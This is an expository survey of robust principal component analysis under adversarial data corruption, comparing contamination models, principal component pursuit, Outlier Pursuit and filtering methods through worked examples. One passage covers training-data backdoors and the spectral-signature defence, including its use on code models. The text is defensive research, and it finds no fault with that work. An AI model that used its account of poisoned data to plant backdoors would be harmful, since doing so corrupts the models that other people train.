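# Robust principal component analysis under adversarial corruption, with and without assumptions about the clean data

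## Principal components and what a few planted points do to them

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each item in the data is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. PCA replaces the original axes with a few new ones that keep as much of the spread between the points as possible. The method goes back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling in the early twentieth century. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate it with nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth. The first two directions carry 78.8% and 16.7% of the total variance, so a two-dimensional plot keeps over 95% of it. The first direction is roughly the overall size of a tooth, and the second is an aspect of its shape.

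The same review notes that PCA is inherently sensitive to outliers. Robust PCA under adversarial corruption is the study of what one can still recover after an adversary has replaced some of the points. Algorithms with proofs exist, but most of the proofs assume something about the clean data, meaning the data set before the adversary changed it. Some proofs need the exact mean and covariance of the clean data, but more often they need only that the data belong to a well-behaved family. Someone who has just received a possibly poisoned data set may be able to justify few of these assumptions.

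### Greatest variance, least distance

The data are n points, each a vector x with d coordinates, and their mean is μ. Their d-by-d covariance matrix S is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The second-moment matrix is the average of xxᵀ, with no mean subtracted. It equals S + μμᵀ, so the two matrices are equal when the mean is zero, which is why theorems about PCA often assume a zero mean.

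A direction is a vector v of length one. The coordinate of a point x along v is v·x, and the variance of these coordinates over the data set is vᵀSv. An eigenvector of S is a nonzero vector that S scales without turning, so that Sv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The variance along an eigenvector of length one is λ. The covariance matrix S has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Any direction v is a combination of these eigenvectors, scaled to length one, with coefficients c₁, …, c_d whose squares add up to one. The variance along v is c₁²λ₁ + … + c_d²λ_d, a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is at most λ₁. The top eigenvector reaches this maximum and is called the first principal component. (Jolliffe and Cadima prefer to keep the term for the projected values v·x, but work on robust PCA generally uses it for the direction.) The top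 k eigenvectors span the best k-dimensional subspace, which carries variance λ₁ + … + λ_k.

Pearson started from a different problem, finding the line or plane closest to a cloud of points, but the answer is the same. For a line through the mean in the direction v, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared distance of a point from the mean as the square of its coordinate along the line plus the square of its distance to the line. Averaged over the data, the total variance equals the variance along v plus the mean squared distance to the line. The total does not depend on v, so the line with the most variance along it also has the smallest mean squared distance to the points. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the argument for any number of dimensions.

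### One point among a hundred

Both versions of PCA square a distance, and a small example shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose there are 25 points at each of (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The mean is zero, the horizontal variance is 4, the vertical variance is 1, and the first principal component is horizontal. Now suppose an attacker replaces one of the points at (2, 1) with a point on the vertical axis at height r. The horizontal variance drops to 3.96 whatever r is. The rest depends on r as follows.

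| Height r of the planted point | Vertical coordinate of the mean | Vertical variance | Turn of the first component | Clean variance along it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.98 | 0.5° | 4.00 |
| 17 | 0.16 | 3.85 | 9° | 3.93 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 4.20 | 86° | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 4.95 | 89° | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100.01 | 90° | 1.00 |

The planted point has almost no effect at height 10, but at height 20 it turns the first component by 89 degrees, and the direction that PCA returns has only a quarter as much clean variance as the correct one. With the point at height 20, the squared distances from the horizontal axis sum to 499, of which the 99 clean points contribute 99 and the planted point 400. The squared distances from the vertical axis sum to 396, all from the clean points. The vertical line is therefore the better fit by PCA's least-squares criterion, although it fits the 99 clean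 points worse.

A single point at distance r shifts the mean by about r/n, so an adversary who moves one sample far enough can make the error of the mean as large as desired, as Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. The same point adds about r²/n to the variance in its own direction, so moving it ten times as far multiplies its effect on the variance by a hundred. More generally, if a share ε of the points sits at distance r along the second eigenvector, they add about εr² to the variance in that direction, and the first component flips to it once this exceeds the gap λ₁ − λ₂. In the example, the gap is 3 and ε is 0.01, so the flip occurs near r = √300, or 17.3. With five planted points instead of one, it occurs near r = 7.7. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*,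 describe the general danger that outliers inflate the variance along directions where the clean data have little.

Throwing away points that lie far from the rest works in two dimensions, but it stops working as the dimension grows. Suppose the clean points have variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates. A typical clean point then has length close to 100, because 10,000 squares of average size 1 add up to 10,000. If the adversary plants 1% of the points at length 100, all in one direction, each is about as long as a typical clean point, yet together they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. According to Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the central difficulty of the field is that outliers can do serious harm as a group even when they can't be identified individually.

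The large variance is also a trace of the group, however, which is why PCA matters to people who train models on data they do not fully control. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered an image classifier trained on outside data, some of which carries a backdoor, a small mark that makes the trained network assign any image bearing it to a class of the attacker's choice. They ran PCA on the network's representations, the vectors of internal activations it assigns to its inputs, because the images themselves vary too much for the poisoned ones to stand out. When they added marked images of aeroplanes labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the centred representations, a measure of the spread along the first component, rose from 1194 to 1613. The defence is to remove the images with the largest squared coordinates along that component and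 then retrain. According to Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, it has become a widely used benchmark defence for models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still flags samples by their coordinate along the top direction. The defender computes this direction from data that include the attacker's points, and would like to know how far to trust it.

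### What the adversary may do

The answer depends on what the adversary can see and change. Most recent theory uses a model called strong contamination, which Diakonikolas and Kane define as follows. Someone draws n clean points from an unknown distribution. The adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points, where ε is the corrupted fraction and must be less than one half. The algorithm receives the resulting n points without being told which were replaced. The clean points that remain are inliers, and the points the adversary put in are outliers. (In subspace recovery, "inlier" often means a point near the sought subspace instead, and "outlier" a point away from it.) The replacement step does not use the distribution, so the same adversary can act on any fixed list of n points.

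Peter Huber's model of 1964 is older and milder. Each point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a noise distribution with probability ε. The adversary chooses the noise distribution without seeing the sample. Kamath points out that this adversary can't adapt the outliers to the points drawn or remove clean points. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes a smaller difference, which is that the number of outliers in Huber's model equals εn only on average. With 100 points and ε = 0.01, about 37% of samples contain no outliers and about 26% contain two or more. This hardly matters for large n. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) observes that an adversary who sees the sample and has a budget only slightly above ε can imitate Huber's, except with negligible probability. A guarantee proved under strong contamination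 therefore also holds in Huber's model at nearly the same ε, but one proved only for Huber's model may fail against the stronger adversary.

For PCA, an adversary's power to remove points is more troubling than its power to add them. Suppose 99 clean points lie on the vertical axis within distance 1 of the origin and one lies far to the right. The first component of the clean data is nearly horizontal. An adversary with a budget of one point can delete the distant one, leaving no evidence in the data that the horizontal direction mattered. Huber's adversary can obscure a direction with noise, but it cannot choose which clean points go missing.

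Seeing the data, by contrast, helps an adversary less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an algorithm which withstands an adversary who commits to the corruption before the sample is drawn also withstands one who sees the sample first, provided that it runs on a random subsample of a larger data set. In their theorem, strong contamination corresponds to an adversary who may shift the whole distribution slightly, with removal allowed, and not to Huber's adversary. The theorem as it stands requires the larger data set to grow with the fourth power of the subsample size, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, 10¹² points would support a subsample of a thousand. Some polynomial growth is unavoidable. For a training set of fixed size, the theorem is mainly of conceptual interest, and it does not restore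 clean points that the adversary has removed.

### Three ways to score an answer

There are three common ways to measure the quality of a direction or subspace that an algorithm computes from corrupted data, and they can give very different results.

Captured variance is the variance of the clean data along the returned direction, usually given as a share of the largest possible value, λ₁. For a k-dimensional subspace, it is the sum of the variances along k perpendicular directions in the subspace, compared with λ₁ + … + λ_k. In the example with the point at height 20, the captured variance is 1 out of a possible 4. Diakonikolas and colleagues state their results in this form.

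One can also measure the angle between the returned direction and the true first component, or the square of its sine. For two subspaces of the same dimension, the usual measure is the largest angle that any vector in one makes with the other. In the example the angle is 89 degrees, so the answer is poor by this measure too.

The remaining measure is the number of points within a distance τ of the returned subspace. This is the natural score for robust subspace recovery, the problem of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains, or nearly contains, most of the points. *RANSAC Revisited* (2025) studies clean samples that lie in a low-dimensional space up to some noise, after an adversary has replaced a share ε of them. Under this measure, moving an outlier farther away doesn't increase its influence, because a point at height 2,000 counts for no more than a point at height 20. But the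 result can depend on τ. With τ = 1, the horizontal axis in the example has 99 points near it and the vertical axis has one. With τ = 2, the horizontal axis still has 99 but the vertical axis has all 100, so the planted point gives the vertical axis the higher score.

Captured variance and angle can give very different measures of an attack's success when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. Suppose the example is shrunk so that the clean points sit at (±1, ±0.995), again with 25 at each place. The horizontal variance is then 1 and the vertical variance is 0.99. Replacing one of the upper-right points with a point at (0, 3), only about twice as far from the origin as the clean points, turns the first component by 83 degrees. Measured by angle, the attack has succeeded almost completely, but the clean variance along the new direction is 0.99, a loss of only one percent. When the eigenvalues are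 exactly equal, every direction in the plane gives the same reconstruction error, as *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) notes, so there is no unique first component to recover.

In two dimensions, a direction at angle θ from the first component captures a variance of exactly λ₁ − (λ₁ − λ₂) sin²θ, so the share of variance lost is the relative gap, (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁, times sin²θ. If a theorem guarantees a loss of at most 1% and the relative gap is 50%, then sin²θ is at most 0.02, so θ is at most about 8 degrees. If the relative gap is 1%, the same guarantee allows any angle.

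Jambulapati, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions*, extend this to higher dimensions by choosing a threshold Γ and counting as error only the part of the answer that lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues below (1 − Γ)λ₁. If Δ is the squared length of that part, each unit of Δ reduces the captured variance by at least Γλ₁, so an answer that loses a share δ of the variance has Δ at most δ/Γ. Conversely, an answer with a given Δ loses at most a share Δ + Γ. A bound on the angle is therefore more informative when a gap exists, but a guarantee on captured variance is safer when nobody knows whether one does. Captured variance also has a practical advantage, according to Jambulapati and colleagues, because in robust PCA it is easier to certify than alignment with particular eigenvectors.

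## Different problems that share the name robust PCA

Strong contamination lets an adversary replace whole points. Much of the work called robust PCA deals with other kinds of corruption, such as errors in scattered entries of the data matrix or small changes to every point. The theorems rely on different assumptions about the clean data, and a guarantee against one kind of corruption may be useless against another.

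An example with forged data illustrates the differences. The data form a matrix M with 10,000 rows, one for each point, and 400 columns, one for each coordinate. The clean rows lie in a subspace spanned by five perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all 1/20 or −1/20. Each clean row is a sum of these five vectors with plus or minus signs, balanced across the rows so that the mean is zero and the variance along each vector is 1. The adversary replaces 100 rows (1%) with copies of a single vector of length 20, which is perpendicular to the clean subspace and whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The copies add a variance of nearly 4 in their own direction, so ordinary PCA returns almost exactly that direction as the first component, although the clean data have no variance along it.

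### Scattered entries

Robust PCA probably most often means the problem that Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) defined in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*. A matrix M is the sum of a low-rank matrix L, whose rows all lie in a space of few dimensions, and a sparse matrix S, whose entries are mostly zero but can otherwise be arbitrarily large. The task is to recover L and S from M alone. In surveillance video, with one frame per column, L is the static background and S contains the people who walk in front of it.

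A direct search for the lowest rank and the fewest nonzero entries is intractable, so their method, principal component pursuit (PCP), uses a convex substitute for each:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + α‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M.

Here ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and the nuclear norm ‖L‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of L. A matrix of rank k has a singular value decomposition, which is a sum of k terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The singular values σᵢ are positive, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with an entry for each row, and the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with an entry for each column. The weight α is one over the square root of the larger dimension of M, so the user has nothing to tune.

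Some matrices have no correct split. The matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else has rank one and only one nonzero entry, so it could be all L or all S. PCP would assign it to S, but only because the entry adds 1 to the objective as part of L and the smaller amount α as part of S.

To exclude such cases, Candès and colleagues assume that L is incoherent. Let U be the matrix with columns uᵢ and V the matrix with columns vᵢ. For n points with d coordinates, incoherence with parameter ν (papers usually write μ) means that every row of U has squared length at most νk/n, every row of V has squared length at most νk/d, and no entry of UVᵀ exceeds √(νk/(nd)) in absolute value. The squared lengths of the rows of U add up to k, so ν limits how far the largest can exceed the average, k/n. When ν is small, the low-rank structure does not depend much on any single point or coordinate.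 In the ambiguous matrix, one row of U has length one, so ν is at least n.

The sparse part needs an assumption too, because it could itself have low rank. If the errors cancel the first column of L, no method can restore that column. Candès and colleagues therefore assume that the positions of the errors are uniformly random. They prove that PCP then recovers L and S exactly with probability at least 1 − cN⁻¹⁰, where N is the larger dimension of M, provided that the rank of L is at most ρ₁ min(n, d)/(ν (log N)²) and the number of wrong entries is at most ρ₂nd. They do not specify the constants c, ρ₁ and ρ₂, so the theorem shows that PCP tolerates some fixed share of wrong entries, but not how large that share is.

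An attacker who forges rows also chooses the positions of the wrong entries. In the example, only 1% of the entries are wrong and the clean rows are incoherent, with ν about 5, but the wrong entries fill 100 complete rows, a pattern that random placement essentially never produces. PCP fails here. If the rows of L stay in the clean subspace, the absolute values of the entries of S must sum to at least 40,000, or 400 for each forged row. With α = 0.01, this adds at least 400 to the objective. Leaving the forged rows in L adds at most 200, because 100 copies of a vector of length 20 form a rank-one matrix with singular value 20 × √100. The optimal L therefore has rows outside the clean subspace. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the objective, which has no separate way to downweight an entire outlying row.

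Candès and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which does not assume that the wrong entries are in random positions but allows far fewer of them. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, the earlier theorem allows at most eight wrong entries in any column, even at rank one with ν = 1. Forging 1% of the rows puts 100 wrong entries in every column, which exceeds this limit.

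Incoherence, however, is not always needed. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Robust PCA*, Kong, Qiao and Sen (2023) assume that the clean points are Gaussian in an arbitrary unknown k-dimensional subspace and that the adversary can corrupt s randomly chosen coordinates of every point. Their algorithm recovers the subspace, enlarged to include the mean, as long as ks is at most a small constant times d. They also point out that an adversary who could choose the coordinates might erase all information about the subspace. For example, if the subspace uses only the first k coordinates, the adversary could corrupt those k in every point.

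Work from 2026 has improved the algorithms more than it has relaxed these assumptions. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (Gong, Lai and Ma, 2026) writes L as a product of two thin matrices and minimises the sum of absolute residuals. On test matrices of size 10,000 by 8,000 and rank 200, this took an average of 199 seconds, against 479 for PCP, with smaller error. The paper's theorem still assumes incoherence and random error positions. Under those assumptions, the true factorisations are local minima if the thin matrices have exactly the rank of L, and saddle points if they allow a higher rank. The paper also shows that for any nonzero L and any set of positions, some choice of errors in those positions makes a wrong factorisation fit better than the true one.

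Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis via $\ell_0$ Alternating Minimization*, penalise the number of nonzero entries in S directly, which avoids PCP's tendency to shrink the errors it finds. Their algorithm alternates between solving for S and solving for L. They prove that it approaches a point that neither step alone can improve, but that point need not be the true split. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis*, observe that real data often violate the classical assumptions, and construct confidence intervals for missing entries of L that hold for any noise distribution. The entries must be missing at random, and the coverage is an average over them, so it does not bound the error of a principal direction.

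### Whole points outside a subspace

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, allow the adversary to corrupt entire points. They write each point as a column of M, which is why this literature speaks of corrupted columns. The inliers lie exactly in an unknown k-dimensional subspace, and the outliers can be anywhere. Their program, Outlier Pursuit, is

minimise ‖L‖∗ + α(‖c₁‖ + … + ‖cₙ‖) subject to L + C = M,

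where cᵢ is the part of C that belongs to point i and ‖cᵢ‖ is its ordinary length. PCP adds up the sizes of single entries, whereas Outlier Pursuit adds up the lengths of whole points, which favours solutions in which C is zero for most points. The subspace spanned by the points of L is the estimate, and the points with a nonzero part in C are the suspected outliers. Rotating the data does not affect the method's performance, which is not true of PCP.

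The condition on the clean data restricts only the points, not the coordinates. It is the bound on the rows of U given above (of V, when the points are columns), with n replaced by the number of inliers, (1 − ε)n. Whitening the inliers means changing coordinates linearly within the subspace so that their second-moment matrix becomes the identity. After whitening, the smallest value of νk that satisfies the condition is the largest squared length of any inlier, so the condition limits how far any clean point can lie from the origin relative to the others. Some such condition is necessary, because if only one clean point has a component along some direction in the subspace, an adversary can delete that point, and the remaining clean points don't reveal the direction.

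Xu and colleagues prove that Outlier Pursuit recovers the subspace exactly, and identifies every outlier that does not lie in it, if

ε/(1 − ε) ≤ 9/(121νk).

With α = 3/(7√(εn)), the user needs an upper bound on the number of outliers but not k or ν. At ε = 1% the condition becomes νk ≤ 7.36. The clean rows in the example have squared length 5, and after whitening the inliers' squared lengths stay below 5.3 whichever 100 rows the adversary replaces. The theorem therefore applies, and Outlier Pursuit recovers the clean subspace from the data on which PCP fails. It does so because treating the forged rows as outliers adds 3/70 times their total length of 2,000, or about 86, to the objective, while leaving them in L would still add 200.

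The margin is narrow, however. If the clean rows had Gaussian coordinates along the same five directions, about a fifth of them would have a squared length above 7.36 after whitening, and the theorem would no longer apply. Noise is a more serious problem, since real data rarely lie exactly in a subspace. The version of the theorem that allows noise replaces 9/121 with 9/1024, so at ε = 1% it requires νk ≤ 0.87, which is impossible because νk is never below 1. These constants come from the proof, and the method may well work when the theorem's conditions are not met.

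No method can recover the subspace in general once ε reaches 1/(k + 1). Suppose equally many points lie on each of k + 1 perpendicular axes, and an adversary planted one of these groups. Any k of the groups span a k-dimensional subspace, and it is impossible to tell from the data which group was planted. This is true even though ν has its best possible value of 1 in this construction. If 1% of the rows are forged, the limit is reached at k = 99.

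Later work tolerates a constant share of outliers at much higher rank, but only by restricting the outliers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of Exact Recoverability of Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, scale every outlier to length one and require the largest singular value of the resulting matrix to stay below a fraction of √(log n). An adversary can violate this condition by pointing the outliers the same way, which is also the natural way to turn a principal component. For 10,000 points, √(log n) is about 3, whereas 100 identical forged rows give a singular value of 10. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Matrix Completion with Corrupted Columns*, extend the problem to matrices with many missing entries.

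### A small change to every point

*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary that can change every point, but only slightly. In the main case, each coordinate can move by at most δ, as it might when someone rounds the data to a few bits. These small changes add up in high dimensions, so a point with 400 coordinates can move as far as 20δ.

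How much this matters for PCA depends on the direction. To push a point as far as possible along a unit vector v, the adversary adds δ to each coordinate where v is positive and subtracts δ where v is negative, which moves the point along v by δ(|v₁| + … + |v_d|). The sum is 1 for a coordinate axis and √d for a direction that weights all coordinates equally, so the adversary can move points much less far along directions concentrated on few coordinates.

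The parameter κ extends this sum to subspaces. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the subspace. Then κ is the operator norm ‖Π‖_{∞→2}, the greatest Euclidean length that Πy can have when every coordinate of y lies between −1 and 1. It also equals the largest value of |v₁| + … + |v_d| among unit vectors v in the subspace. A perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most δ moves the projection of any point by at most κδ.

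For a k-dimensional subspace, κ lies between √k and √d. Awasthi and colleagues measured κ on the CIFAR-10 images, represented by 1,024 frequency coordinates per colour channel. Subspaces of dimension 200 kept more than 99% of the signal, with κ between 19 and 21. At that dimension κ can range from 14 to 32, so the images have some of the required concentration, though not an extreme amount.

The 2019 results are worst-case results, valid for any fixed clean data set. Let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of the clean matrix A, and suppose that some k-dimensional subspace with parameter κ leaves only a share β of this sum outside it. From the perturbed data, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a subspace of dimension at most k whose own parameter is O(κ) and which leaves outside at most

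O(β + η)‖A‖² + O(1/η) δ²κ²n

for any η > 0. The algorithm shrinks every entry towards zero by δ, stopping at zero, so that the total squared size is no greater than that of the clean data. It then solves a convex relaxation of the search for a concentrated subspace and rounds the solution to a projection. The proof assumes no distribution, only that a concentrated subspace fits the clean data well. Awasthi and colleagues also show that an error of order δ²κ²n is unavoidable.

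A variant measures the error by the largest singular value of what the subspace leaves out. Its algorithm either returns a subspace or reports bad input. It reports bad input only if the perturbation as a whole was large or no concentrated subspace fits the clean data. If it returns a subspace, the error bound is guaranteed only when every change stayed within δ.

*Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan, 2020) assumes that the clean points are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, and bounds the distance from the returned subspace to the span of the top k eigenvectors of the true covariance. The bound requires a gap between the eigenvalues λ_k and λ_{k+1}. The squared distance between the projections onto these two subspaces is at most of order κδ√(kλ₁)/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}), plus a sampling error that vanishes as n grows.

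They also prove that this dependence on κ is nearly optimal for every covariance, over a broad range of δ. Given any such Gaussian, they construct a second one whose samples the adversary can make look like samples from the first, even though their top subspaces are almost as far apart as the upper bound allows. In 10,000 dimensions, with k = 1 and eigenvalues and gap of order one, a direction spread over all coordinates has κ = 100, so δ must be well below 0.01 for the error to be small. If κ is 5, δ need only be well below 0.2.

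This model thus favors directions concentrated on a few coordinates, whereas PCP needs directions that spread over many. This preference connects the model to sparse PCA, which looks for components with few nonzero coordinates. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the radius δ as part of the fitting criterion. When there are fewer points than coordinates and the data matrix has full row rank, the solution for small δ is the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coordinates, and once δ exceeds a threshold, the only solution is zero.

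Neither set of results helps with the forged rows. Turning a clean row into the forged vector changes at least one coordinate by 1 or more, so the model covers the attack only if δ is at least 1. The clean subspace has κ = 20, so δ²κ²n is at least 400n, while the total squared size of the clean data is only 5n. The worst-case bound is therefore weaker than the trivial bound of 5n, which holds because no subspace can leave out more than all of the data. A more concentrated subspace would not help, because κ² is at least 5 for any five-dimensional subspace and the bound would still be at least 5n. The Gaussian theorem does not apply either, because it requires κδ to be small compared with the eigenvalue gap, and here it is not.

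### Points replaced at will

Proofs under strong contamination usually rely on a limit on how far the clean points spread in each direction. The theorems do not usually require those points to lie near a low-dimensional subspace. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) restates one such theorem from earlier work. It assumes that the clean points are independent draws from a distribution with bounded support and bounded fourth moments. Fourth moments are averages of fourth powers, and bounding them limits the weight of the tails. The corrupted fraction must be at most 1/36, or about 2.8%, and the algorithm takes this fraction as an input. With enough samples, the algorithm estimates the top eigenvector of the clean second-moment matrix.

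The forged data set is within these limits if the clean rows were independent draws, since ε is 1% and every clean row has squared length 5. Adding bounded noise to the clean rows would not violate the assumptions, but the theorem for Outlier Pursuit would no longer apply. However, the assumptions are now about the distribution behind the clean data, and the defender has only a sample that the adversary has edited. From here on, "robust PCA" refers to this problem.

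| What the adversary may change | Assumption on the clean data | Limit on the damage | Does it cover the 1% of forged rows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered entries, by any amount (Candès and colleagues) | Low rank, spread over many points and coordinates | Random positions, at most a fixed share of entries | No, and PCP fails on the example |
| Whole points, if the rest lie in a subspace (Xu and colleagues) | Exactly low rank, with no point far out after whitening | ε/(1 − ε) ≤ 9/(121νk) | Yes, but not once the clean rows contain noise |
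| Every coordinate, by at most δ (Awasthi and colleagues, worst case) | A subspace concentrated on few coordinates fits well | δ²κ²n small compared with the total squared size | No, the bound exceeds the total |
| Every coordinate, by at most δ (Awasthi and colleagues, Gaussian) | Gaussian, with an eigenvalue gap and a concentrated top subspace | κδ small compared with the gap | No |
| Whole points, with anything (*Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*) | Independent draws, bounded support and fourth moments | ε ≤ 1/36 | Yes, given enough samples |

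## What it means to know the clean mean and covariance

The main theorems about PCA under strong contamination need a different kind of knowledge from the mean and covariance of the clean data. A common objection to robust PCA is that it needs these moments, which the owner of a poisoned data set does not have. If the theorems required them, they would be pointless, because a defender who knew the clean covariance could compute the principal components from it without looking at the data. Known moments are useful for other tasks, mainly finding the planted points and estimating an unknown mean, and some methods for those tasks require them.

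### Finding points that PCA overlooks

Suppose the clean points have 100 coordinates and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The variance is 50 along the first coordinate and 1 along each of the others. The adversary picks a fraction ε = 1% of the points at random and adds 10 to their second coordinate. This raises the variance of the second coordinate by ε(1 − ε) × 10², or 0.99.

| Variance along | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Each other coordinate |
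|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | 50 | 1.99 | 1 |
| After whitening with the clean covariance | 1 | 1.99 | 1 |
| After whitening with the corrupted covariance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary PCA works well as an estimator here, since its first component is still the first axis, up to sampling error, and captures the full clean variance of 50. But it fails to detect the planted points because their first coordinates are typical, so about 99% of the points that the defence of Tran and colleagues removes would be clean.

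A defender who knows the clean covariance can use it to whiten the data, here by dividing the first coordinate by √50. The second coordinate then has the largest variance, 1.99, well above the roughly 1.2 that sampling noise alone would produce with 10,000 points. Along the second axis, the planted points lie around 10, while fewer than one clean point in a million lies beyond 5 in either direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect to find backdoor examples, with robust estimates in place of the true mean and covariance.

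Whitening with the covariance of the corrupted data makes the variance 1 in every direction, whatever the adversary did. Here, it divides the second coordinate by √1.99. The planted points are still about seven standard deviations from the mean, but the second moments can no longer be used to find their direction.

The corruption still shows in the fourth moments. The average fourth power of the standardised second coordinate is about 26.5, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. However, the defender must know that the clean data are close to Gaussian to treat this as evidence of tampering, because a clean coordinate with heavy tails could give the same number. Knowing the family of the clean distribution can thus substitute for knowing its covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method of this kind for estimating the covariance of a corrupted Gaussian, in which each step removes points based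 on the fourth moments.

An estimated covariance is useful for detection only if its relative error is small in every direction. If the defender estimates the quiet variance as 1.1 instead of 1, the planted direction still has a whitened variance of 1.81. But if the defender estimates the loud variance as 25 instead of 50, the first coordinate has a whitened variance of 2 and outranks the planted direction. Using PCA as an estimator is less demanding, since it only requires finding a direction with nearly the largest variance.

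The robust PCA theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires about d/ε² points. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives an algorithm that learns the whole covariance of a zero-mean Gaussian, which requires about d²/ε² points. In 100 dimensions with ε = 1%, these come to one million and 100 million points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues also cite evidence, from a restricted model of computation, that no fast algorithm can robustly estimate the covariance with substantially fewer than d² points, even when the error is measured only in the worst direction.

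### From exact moments to no assumptions

Robust methods can differ greatly in how much they assume about the clean data, and the strongest assumption is exact knowledge of the moments. For example, the basic filter that Diakonikolas and Kane present estimates an unknown mean when the clean covariance is the identity. It looks for a direction in which the variance is well above 1 and removes points from the tails along it. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) points out that any other known covariance reduces to the identity case, because one can rescale the data, run the method and scale the estimate back.

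Another filter uses only one number from the clean covariance. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which is about combining vectors from many sources when some may be malicious, describes a method that repeatedly removes points along the direction of largest variance until that variance falls below a threshold. The threshold is between √20 and 9 times the largest clean variance, which the method gets from separate, clean samples. In the example, the threshold would be at least 224, so the filter would stop immediately and remove none of the planted points. This does little harm if the goal is to estimate the mean, because the planted points shift it by only 0.1. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, an estimator needs to remove only the outliers that can substantially change its answer.

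The objection is correct for these two filters, because they need clean moments, or at least a number computed from them. But knowing the covariance can make the estimate of the mean more accurate. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the best possible error is of order ε√log(1/ε) if the clean data have identity covariance and sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian. It is of order √ε if the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. At ε = 1%, these errors are about 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors.

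Theorems about PCA itself usually begin one level down, with a known centre and an unknown covariance. Jambulapati, Li and Tian (2020), in *Robust Sub-Gaussian Principal Component Analysis and Width-Independent Schatten Packing*, assume that the clean points are independent draws with mean zero and that, for some constant c, every direction v of length one and every number t,

E[exp(t v·x)] ≤ exp(c t² vᵀΣv / 2).

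Here E is the average over the clean distribution and Σ is its covariance. The bound scales with the variance in each direction, so it limits the shape of the tails without fixing any entry of Σ. A distribution with variance 50 in one direction and 1 in the others can satisfy the bound with the same c as one with variance 1 everywhere.

Their algorithm does not need Σ because it only estimates the clean variance along one direction at a time. It finds the top direction of the corrupted data and estimates the clean variance along it by a method that limits the influence of extreme points. If the estimate is close to the observed variance, the algorithm returns the direction. This is safe when the tails are light, because an adversary who replaces few points then cannot lower the variance much in any direction. The largest observed variance is therefore at least about λ₁, and the returned direction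 has nearly that much clean variance. If the estimate is well below the observed variance, planted points must be causing the excess, so the algorithm reduces the weight of the extreme points and tries again.

A known centre alone would guarantee nothing, since an adversary could still delete the few clean points that carry most of the variance in some direction. The tail bound rules this out. The next level keeps the family but drops the known centre. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) assumes Gaussian data, a covariance with all eigenvalues between two positive constants, and a known set of candidate covariances. It measures error as the square root of the summed squared errors of the matrix entries. Even with unlimited data, the best achievable error is at least of order ε and at most of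 order ε log(1/ε), provided the set of candidates is not itself smaller than this. A defender who knows the data are Gaussian can therefore get close to the clean covariance, but cannot recover it exactly while ε stays fixed.

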